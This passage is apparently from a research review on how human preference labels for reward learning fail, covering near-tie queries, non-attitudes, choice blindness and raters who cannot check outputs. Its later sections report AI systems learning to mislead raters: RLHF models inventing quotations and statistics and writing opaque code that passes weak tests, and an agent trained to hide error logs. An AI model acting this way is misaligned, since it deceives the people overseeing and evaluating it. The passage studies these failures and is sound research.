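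The error is more serious when raters cannot judge the options at all, because their answers can mislead the learner, whereas comparing two identical clips only wastes the rater's time. Suppose the learner asks about the two proofs in a field that none of the raters has studied, and considers two rewards equally likely, one that favours proof A by 4 and one that favours proof B by 4. It expects raters to choose correctly 98% of the time, and so expects to gain 0.87 bits from the question. If the rater guesses, her answer contains no information, but the learner's confidence in whichever reward matches her guess still rises from 50% to 98%.

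Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the human, and suggest learning that model for each user. Their experiments were unlikely to reveal the problem, because the questions came from simple simulators in which a car or a robot arm moves in ways that people can follow. Their formula has no counterpart to ReQueST's λ, which penalises implausible behaviour, but a developer could add a penalty through the cost assigned to each question. In one simulation, the researchers assigned a higher cost to pairs that differed in several features at once, because these may be harder to interpret. However, the developer would have to know in advance what raters find confusing.

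To reduce strange behaviour, Kadokawa and colleagues restrict the robot's sideways speed, rotation and collisions during training, partly because unrealistic movement may make labelling less accurate. For near-ties, they train a network on past "can't decide" answers to predict whether people will be able to judge a new pair, and they reward the robot for behaviour that is easy to tell apart from earlier behaviour. Most of the evaluation used a simulated annotator, whose threshold came from the five people's answers. At the strictest threshold, removing the reward for distinguishable behaviour more than tripled the number of questions needed. Methods that compared clips from a single policy did not reach the target within 2,000 questions.

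*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also learns from skipped questions. Its main comparison, against a method that chooses the pairs on which several reward models disagree most, shows the drift towards near-ties directly. With a simulated labeller who skips pairs of similar quality, the disagreement method found a usable pair only 13% to 32% of the time across four tasks, compared with 47% to 76% for CLARIFY.

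The researchers then used human labellers to teach a simulated figure to walk, with 100 answers in each of three runs.

| | CLARIFY | Maximum disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Questions people could answer | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Score of the trained walker | 421 | 266 |

The methods differed more in how accurately people answered than in how often they skipped. With the disagreement method, people answered more than half the questions but got a third of those wrong, so a skip button alone did not keep bad questions from adding errors to the data.

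Making questions as easy as possible did not work either. When Mu and colleagues selected only the pairs most likely to be clear, success with the simulated labeller fell from 78% to 61% on one task and from 68% to 49% on another. They suspect that the chosen pairs were too similar to one another, which would leave the learner with little new to learn from each answer.

Skips could also identify bizarre pairs, if raters skip those as readily as near-ties. Neither study tested this, since the simulated labellers in both skipped only when two options were close in quality. A rater who wrongly thinks she can judge a pair will not skip it, so her answers would train the learner to treat such pairs as easy to judge.

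### Choosing comparisons for language models

Active selection for language models usually ignores how hard a pair is for the rater to judge. *CoAct* (2026) describes the standard rules, one of which picks the prompts for which the model's replies are most unpredictable, while another picks the pairs for which the model's predicted winner is least certain under the Bradley–Terry formula. An "oracle" then supplies the label. Neither rule distinguishes pairs the model has not yet learned to judge from pairs that nobody could judge.

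Newer methods differ in which pairs they select. Zhao and Jun favour pairs whose winner is still in doubt, but they evaluated their algorithms on existing preference data sets and synthetic data, so no rater had to answer the questions the algorithms would have chosen. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, instead select pairs of replies with a large predicted gap in quality, because they consider such pairs good for fine-tuning. They match or beat standard data sets with as little as a sixth of the labels. These pairs should also be easier for people to judge than near-ties, but a predicted gap is no more reliable here than in the case of the two proofs.

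It is also unclear how much careful selection helps. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared careful selection with random choice while training models of up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons of their own replies. The careful method selected the most unpredictable prompts, then the pairs with the largest gap in reward implied by the model. It gave little or no improvement over random pairs, although each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help the weakest model, where random selection sometimes caused general ability to collapse.

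The labels came from reward models and from AI judges in the GPT-5 family, not from people. An AI judge will give a verdict on two nearly identical replies as readily as on any others, so the experiment could not show whether selection spares human raters from questions they can't meaningfully answer. The benefit could be large, since both replies come from the same model and may often be alike. Oh and colleagues also tested only one selection method, which avoids near-ties by design.

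Another remedy is to choose the rater as well as the question. Liu and colleagues describe methods that send each comparison to the annotator whose expertise should be most useful. This could help with the two proofs, which a specialist may find easy to compare, but not with the speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, which look the same to everyone.

### Response time as a sign of difficulty

If raters hesitate over hard questions, a developer could measure difficulty from response times without adding a button. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard model from psychology called drift-diffusion, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries and the rater chooses the matching option. The evidence tends to reach a boundary sooner when the reward gap between the options is large, so raters take longer over near-ties.

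With the boundaries at +1/2 and −1/2, the model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley–Terry. For a reward gap r, the average decision time is

tanh(r/2) / (2r)

The average decision takes 0.25 units of time when the options are tied, 0.12 when the gap between them is 4, and 0.06 when it is 8. Between gaps of 4 and 8, the decision time halves, while A's share of the votes rises only from 98% to 99.97%. Votes are more useful near a tie. If the gap rises from 0 to 0.5, A's share grows from 50% to 62%, while the average time falls by only 2%. Response times can therefore help separate easy questions from hard ones, but they add little information about which option is slightly better in a close pair.

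*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same model of decisions to study networks that adapt to a new rater from examples in their input. It proves that votes alone cannot always reveal her reward, but votes and response times together can. Both results assume that the model describes people correctly. Sawarni and colleagues used the model to simulate all the response times in their experiments, including those for a large collection of real image prompts.

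Real response times have been less useful. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot replies, with four judging each pair. The researchers compared response times only within the same annotator and among texts of similar length, since some people read faster and long replies take longer. Even so, response time was not a useful sign of how strong a preference was. They think the task may have hidden the effect, because the recorded time also included rating the strength of the preference, judging several categories and writing justifications.

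Using agreement among the four annotators worked better, raising the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3 percentage points over the ordinary Bradley–Terry method. But it requires several votes on every pair, and Kaufmann and colleagues discarded the comparisons that raters had explicitly called equal.

Even clean timing data doesn't show why a rater answered quickly. One reply may be obviously better, or she may have given up on comparing two long proofs and picked the one with the neater layout. Under the drift-diffusion model, both quick choices count as strong preferences.

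## Questions on which raters have no settled preference

A rater may understand both options and see a clear difference between them without preferring either. For example, the owner of the plate-fetching robot might have no preference between speeds of 0 and 10 m/s. If the interface requires an answer, she will give one, and it will look the same in the data as an answer based on a real preference.

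Survey researchers and psychologists have spent decades studying the answers people give when they have no settled preference. Some of these answers, called non-attitudes, come from people who have no opinion. Other people form a preference while they answer, which psychologists call a constructed preference. This preference depends on the wording, the order of the options or what they were thinking about at the time.

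### Answers without opinions

The classic evidence on non-attitudes is in Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He analysed a study in which the same Americans answered the same political questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing coins.

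Converse found that an answer from four years ago predicted today's answer as well as one from two years ago did. If people had been changing their minds between interviews, the older answer should have predicted less well. The only plausible simple model he could find that fit this pattern was that some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. Under that model, 13 matches in 20 would mean that six people had an opinion and 14 were guessing, seven of whom matched by chance.

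The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electrical power. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on this question. The model fitted the other questions less well, probably because a few people had really changed their minds.

Badly written questions could also produce unstable answers. To check this, Converse looked at people who had raised a topic unprompted elsewhere in their interviews. Their answers on that topic were considerably more stable, so the questions worked for people who already cared about the issue. The same question may therefore be meaningful to only some raters, and a developer can't tell from the wording alone whether it is a good one.

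### Preferences that depend on the method

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein began in the late 1960s. In one, gamblers at a Las Vegas casino considered two bets. The safer bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average.

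People asked to choose between a safer bet and a long shot split about evenly. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, the long shot got the higher price about 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal.

Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds. In line with this, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when researchers replaced the cash with prizes such as cinema passes. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to discredit the finding by controlling for 13 possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Later experiments did eliminate them, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, and people who rate chatbot replies face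 no comparable conditions.

A person may choose the safer of two bets every time they are asked to pick one, yet put a higher price on the long shot every time they are asked to price both. Repeating either question would not reveal this reversal. So a reward model trained on comparisons could disagree with one trained on numerical scores from the same people.

The disagreement can be large. In another experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of people choosing between two road safety programmes picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in a number that would make them equally attractive. Judging by their numbers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

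Slovic applies this view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and does not suggest that people construct every preference from scratch. Synthetic and off-distribution items are usually unfamiliar, so raters are more likely to construct their preferences when judging them.

### Repeating, rewording and reordering

A developer can look for unsettled preferences by asking the same question later, rewording it, or reversing the order of the two options, none of which should change the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues treat answers that change over time as a sign of a non-attitude, answers that change with the wording as a sign of a constructed preference, and answers that change with the order as a sign that the rater is taking shortcuts.

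A single repeated question provides little evidence of whether a rater is guessing. Someone who guesses between two options will match her first answer half the time, and will give the same answer three times a quarter of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, which they estimate would add about $250 to a $5,000 rating job. Over 20 repeats, a guesser would match about 10 times, while someone who is 90% consistent would match about 18 times.

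Such a check finds raters who guess a lot, but not questions that nobody can answer consistently. Finding those would require many raters to each answer the same question twice, which developers rarely pay for. All three tests also miss differences in how raters understand the question. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, their votes will measure different things even if each rater is entirely consistent.

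### Inconsistent ratings in two data sets

Few preference data sets record the same person judging an item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues used two that contain repeated or very similar items. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people score prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

The researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistencies in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. A wider count of nearly 44,000 PRISM pairs gives 55%, so the estimate depends heavily on which pairs they include. But in about half of the 136 inconsistent pairs from the smaller PRISM set, the chatbot's two replies were not identical, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently.

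The strictest test covers 44 cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to the same reply by the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into four types.

| Type of response | Example | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
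| Constructed preference: the rater forms one on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference, in this case not yet firm | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

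These numbers don't show how common each type is among ordinary ratings, because the researchers looked only at cases that were already inconsistent. They also sorted the cases using their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings, thanks and similar messages as non-attitudes, but this follows largely from how they defined the category. A careless click could also produce the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies also occur among raters who pass attention checks.

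PluriHarms shows that wording affects raters' scores. Three pairs of prompts contained essentially the same request in different words, and 17% of the time a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

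Rewording a prompt sometimes changes individual raters' scores but not the average, and sometimes changes both. For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the individual differences cancelled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49. The two reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, a difference that adding more raters would not remove. However, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between ignoring an alarm and disabling a shutdown.

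### The effect of removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall mean by only 6.6 points. The flips come from simulated votes by five raters. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when the five were drawn only from the more consistent half instead of from all raters, and on 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. Some close verdicts would probably also flip if the researchers removed half the raters at random, but they do not report that comparison.

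It is also doubtful whether this analysis measured inconsistency, because it did not compare answers to the same prompt. The researchers calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided this by how much they varied across random sets of prompts. They treated a high ratio as a sign of unstable preferences.

But a careful rater can also have a high ratio. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm, while another gives 90 to a request for methods and 10 to a question about how to help a friend. The second rater's scores vary more within the theme because she notices a difference that matters. Her average harm score is also lower, which could explain part of the finding that "inconsistent" raters were more permissive. The analysis shows that the choice of raters changes the labels, but not that the excluded answers were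 meaningless. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this kind of filtering improves reward models.

Developers could not easily exclude these raters in advance. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio.

### When an unstable preference is still usable

One reply to this is that preferences need not be perfectly stable to be usable. If a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, the Bradley–Terry model turns this into a weak preference for A, with a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be defensible when the rater is weighing legitimate considerations and different ones come to mind on different occasions.

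They object to treating every 75% this way, because the figure may reflect something the reward model should not learn. Suppose a rater prefers A under three wordings of a question and B under a fourth. A developer who uses all four wordings equally often will record 75% for A, while one who uses only the fourth will record a strong preference for B. The average is meaningful only if the mix of wordings is meaningful, and there is no agreed way to choose that mix.

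All the PRISM and PluriHarms results concern scores for single items, and comparisons may be more stable. A rater's score for a reply could rise from 60 to 85 while she still prefers it to the alternative. Ghafouri and colleagues are also less worried about pairs with a clear winner than about unfamiliar questions and questions of value, such as whether a reply is politically neutral or harmful.

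### Raters who do not notice a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if their answer was switched. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After some choices, a new page showed one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the rater to explain the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the reply the rater had rejected.

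Participants pointed out the error in only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). In one case, a participant chose a reply that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Psychologists call this choice blindness, and first demonstrated it with photographs of faces. The written reasons suggest that many of the original choices were not arbitrary. In 69 of the 200 swaps, the reasons matched the reply that the participant had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. They matched the swapped reply in 42 cases and were too vague to tell in 71. Wu also reports that 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Participants who had a reason for their choice may still have trusted the page over their own memory, or forgotten which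 of two unfamiliar texts they picked. Showing them the same pair again later would better test whether their choices were arbitrary, but Wu leaves this to future work.

The 91% figure is also not an error rate for preference data, because real rating systems do not swap answers. They record the rater's click, which in this experiment came before the swap.

Wu then tried a similar manipulation on fifteen language models. Each model chose between two replies, and a follow-up message calmly stated that the model had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When the first answer gave a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, though six models still rejected the claim nearly every time.

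Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When told that the other reply was much better and asked to reconsider, the median model switched to it 91% of the time. The test included older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so current ones may behave differently. Still, developers who replace human raters with AI judges should not assume that the verdicts are independent of how they ask for them.

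In the third experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 public comparisons after flipping a random share of the labels. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected replies halved with 16% of labels flipped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly, fell only slightly. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who monitors only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of signal.

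The smaller gap is roughly what the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, since flipping 16% of votes turns a gap of 2 into one of about 1.1. Which labels Wu flipped mattered more. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is a concern because raters' preferences are probably least settled on close pairs.

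The experiment does not show how many real labels are wrong. Wu notes that participants agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time and suggests that many labels may be unstable, but two people can disagree even when each has a stable preference. And if a rater has no preference, there is no correct label, so the one they give can't be counted as right or wrong.

### Hypothetical choices and real ones

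Many synthetic questions, such as the trolley problem that Reddy and colleagues used to motivate ReQueST, ask about situations that have never occurred. People's answers may differ from what they would actually do.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets tested this with a live dilemma in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). Each of 192 students entered a laboratory with two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students did not know this beforehand. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

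Students were twice as likely to leave the five mice to be shocked in the hypothetical version as in the live one. The live group had also judged ten written dilemmas one or two weeks earlier. How strongly they favoured minimising total harm in those dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button, but it did predict how quickly they acted, how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt. The written dilemmas therefore measured something about how people think.

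Different students faced the two versions, so the study cannot show how many would have said one thing and done another. In a reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that the study was too small to establish that written dilemmas predict hypothetical choices better than real ones. The results may also depend on the stakes. Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had made similar comparisons earlier. Bostyn and Roets reply that some of those comparisons involved charity meals that the experimenters had added, and that people may react differently to losing a benefit than to suffering harm.

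It is not obvious which answer a reward model should learn. The live choice is better for predicting what people will do. But a student with 20 seconds to act may do something she would not endorse on reflection, so the written answer could be the better guide if a developer wants an AI system to follow people's considered values.

Economists face a related problem when they ask how much people would pay for something that no market sells, such as cleaner air. Respondents may name amounts they would not actually pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. Slovic raises the more basic possibility that there is no stable amount to find. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, asked people about improvements to air quality and to consumer goods. In the version Slovic describes, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better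 computer but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of participants reversed in this way. Both answers were hypothetical, so correcting for hypothetical bias would not show which one to use.

Slovic and two colleagues concluded that surveys should help people construct a value deliberately, by considering each part of the decision in turn. This might produce more defensible answers, but it also gives the survey's designer more influence over them.

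### One-step hypotheticals

In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, AI safety writer Stuart Armstrong tries to keep that influence as small as possible. He observes that people think about very few of their preferences at any moment. Someone writing an email is not thinking about her taste in music or her moral views, but a short question can bring either to mind. Armstrong proposes that an AI system learn people's values from their first reactions to such questions. Each question should be brief and the first one in perhaps a week, so that the system has little chance to change the values it is trying to learn.

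Some of the questions would be new to the person, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a tribe of them turned up today. Armstrong calls these one-step hypotheticals. They go one step beyond what the person already thinks but do not require anyone to work out what she would want if she were much wiser.

A system could not ask every possible question, so it would estimate how the person would answer each one at each time and infer her preferences from the whole pattern. Armstrong expects one-step answers to contradict each other more often than answers to familiar questions do, but not to be random. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019), he imagines a person who prices a small violin differently in the morning, at midday and in the evening, and also when the description mentions that it is handmade. The system could average the prices. It could also try to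 find out whether she really values handmade objects or just reacts to the word, partly by considering which of her own preferences she endorses.

One commenter asked whether these questions reveal a hidden preference or force a choice that the person later sticks to in order to be consistent. Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both. He was not worried about people sticking to forced choices, because the system would never ask most of the questions. Another commenter doubted that first reactions deserve special trust, since opinions usually improve as people think. This is a serious objection, because a rule that stops the system from steering people also stops it from learning what they would conclude after reflection.

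The rule also makes non-attitudes hard to detect. Armstrong accepts that in practice a system could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed, so it would have almost no chance to repeat or reword them. The system could give different wordings to different people and check whether the average answers differ, as they did for the reactor prompts, but this would not show whether any one person has a view.

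Armstrong suggests that the system could learn a person's general habits, such as how the prices she gives vary with the time of day, and use them to correct a single new answer. This could work if her answers shift in a regular way, but not if she has no opinion and answers at random, because then there is no habit to correct for.

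## Outputs that raters cannot check

A rater can also know exactly what she wants but be unable to tell which output provides it, as with the two proofs. If someone told her which proof was sound, she would choose it immediately. The person who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 had a different problem, because no further fact about the greeting would have settled its score.

The tests for unsettled preferences don't detect when a rater cannot check an output. A rater who always trusts the more confidently written proof will give the same answer all 20 times a developer asks the question. If other raters rely on the same cue, they will agree with one another and all be wrong.

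### Why training makes hidden errors more common

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are correct, 30 contain mistakes that raters notice, and 20 contain mistakes that raters miss. Raters approve 70 answers, including 40% of the wrong ones (20 out of 50).

Training discourages the 30 answers that raters rejected, so the model has to replace them. If 10 of the replacements are correct and 20 are wrong but convincing, raters approve all 100 answers, although only 60 are correct. The raters are as careful as before, but the 40 remaining errors are all ones they cannot detect.

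Whether the model learns to be right or to look right depends partly on which is easier. Answering a hard question correctly may require an ability the model lacks, while adopting a confident tone or inventing a reference is easy. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that raters can't tell a sourced answer from one that merely looks sourced unless someone checks, and developers skip this expensive step when they collect preferences.

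### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One of their two tasks came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The model chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

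The other task used programming problems from a collection called APPS. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. In both tasks, raters earned more money for correct judgments.

The researchers compared outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot comparisons. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the collection. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

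| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in share of outputs that raters approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs' correctness barely changed, but raters approved wrong outputs more often. The increase was 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, which the abstract writes as percentages. In relative terms, it was about 60% in both cases. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters judged its reading answers less accurately than they would have by guessing at random.

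Raters tried just as hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or self-contradictory. After training, it argued consistently for one side and invented statistics and quotations that raters found persuasive.

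The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote. They were also harder to read, so raters relied more on those tests. One of these programs passed only 27% of the full set of tests, but the rater accepted it. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate and misled raters far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, not training in general.

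### A dispute about the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that the reward models for the reading task were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The models therefore had little to base a reward on except how convincing the argument sounded.

The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether these shortened passages contained enough information to answer the question, and it rated 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model gave the same answer letter to about 98% of questions.

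Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing text.

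The critics did not repeat the study with human raters and retrained a model in only one of the three settings. For programming, they found that the study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

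In a reply on the same page, the original researchers say that shortened inputs are common in this kind of training, and that they withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. They did not mention this choice in the original paper.

If their reply is right, the reading experiment shows what happens when all the feedback comes from people who have not read the source. It provides little evidence about raters who check some of the text or about models that can find the right answer. The programming result is stronger because its reward depended on running the program.

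The time limits also affect how far the results apply. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words per minute, so raters with three minutes could read about a fifth of it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that more or less capable raters might produce different results.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Reading more carefully doesn't help raters if the evidence is missing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this case mathematically. In one example, an AI agent installs software and a person sees only the log. The agent can run a command in a way that discards error messages, so the person has to guess what an empty log means.

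The analysis describes the rater's guess as a belief function. For each log, this function assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it, and zero to every other sequence. The rater in this model therefore never misreads the log.

Suppose an agent has finished a required installation and could also try to install an optional package, which succeeds half the time. Success is worth 4 to the user, stopping is worth 0, and failure is worth −6 because it damages the existing setup. The agent can stop, try with error messages on, or try with them off. If it tries with them off and fails, the log looks exactly as if it had stopped.

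Suppose also that the rater scores each log by its expected value, given her beliefs about what happened. If she sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10% chance it hides a failure, she gives it 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6. An agent that hides its errors gets 4 when the package works and −0.6 when it fails, for an average of 1.7.

| Agent's action | True average value | Average score if the rater suspects 10% of empty logs | Average score if she suspects all of them |
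|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −0.6 | −6 |
| Try openly | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Try and hide errors | −1 | 1.7 | −1 |

Stopping avoids the error and is best for the user, but hiding the error earns the highest score, so training teaches the agent to hide it. Making the rater more suspicious doesn't fix this. If she assumes that every empty log hides a failure, hiding earns no more than trying openly, but stopping gets the worst score, because she can't tell an agent that stopped from one that concealed a failure. Collecting more votes doesn't help either, because they are all based on the same log. A log that recorded every attempted command and whether it succeeded would make all three scores match the true values.

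People may struggle to judge what an agent did even with a much fuller record. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied AI agents that handle airline and retail customers. Two annotators, including the author, labelled 120 conversations using the company policy, the full transcript and a list of every change to the database. They agreed 84% of the time on whether the agent had handled the task correctly (a kappa of 0.69), but only 65% of the time on whether it had followed the policy.

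After a meeting to clarify the criteria, agreement on policy compliance rose to 74%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still only 0.31 because both annotators now called more conversations compliant. Some of the disagreement was about what compliance means rather than what the agent had done. One question to settle at the meeting was whether an agent breaks the policy if it makes a mistake and later corrects it.

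The annotators identified 11 conversations in which the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling an ineligible reservation. An AI judge based on GPT-4.1 mini, a small older model, approved 10 or 11 of these, even with the policy document in its prompt. The strongest judge approved six without the policy. With the policy, it rejected all 11, but also most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

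A simple rule caught all 11 without using a language model. It compared whether the task required a change to the database with whether a change occurred. Someone has to specify in advance which tasks require a change, and the rule can't check whether an expected change had the right content. But a rater shown this comparison would not have to infer success from a polite conversation.

### More time, experts and reference answers

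What people can check depends partly on how much time they have. The correct answers in the reading test came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, who could settle questions that Wen and colleagues' hurried raters often got wrong. But the study paid up to $3 for a three-minute judgment, so a 15-minute judgment would cost up to $15 at the same rate.

Raters may also use extra time poorly when the material is demanding. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked people to evaluate chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written answers that contained errors. They also confused correctness with other criteria, such as relevance and consistency.

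Another option is to hire experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) argues that people without specialist knowledge can't reliably judge medical advice or the analysis of a geopolitical crisis. It cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regular patterns and experts have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Doctors get such feedback when they find out whether their diagnoses were right, but people who forecast politics decades ahead don't.

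Goldfarb and colleagues had experts use written standards to judge the sources and neutrality of AI answers about the news. Agreement ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of the team work for Forum AI, a company that builds such evaluations and so has an interest in the result. High agreement shows that the experts applied the standards in the same way, but they could still be wrong.

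Experts make mistakes too, and AI systems now sometimes expose them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, using software tools and web search, solved 49.

The researchers had at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In each case, the model's answer matched the corrected solution. A model trained on the original marks would have lost reward for correct answers.

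The researchers found these errors because the model and the expert disagreed. If both had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to check again.

Reference answers let raters check solutions to problems they could not solve themselves, but mistakes in the reference answers carry over into the ratings. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six widely used tests and identified the cause of 308 apparent model errors. The question or reference solution was at fault in 194 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model was actually wrong in only 19. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer expressed the same quantity as √6P/18.

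For four of the six tests, the physicists looked only at questions on which the grader had rejected every one of the model's attempts. Faulty references are much more common among those questions, so these figures don't mean that most reference answers are wrong.

Wrong reference answers become a larger problem as models improve. If 5 out of 100 are wrong, a model that solves half the problems will have about 52 answers rejected, only two or three of them correct. A model that solves 98 may have seven rejected, five of them correct, so most of its penalties are for right answers.

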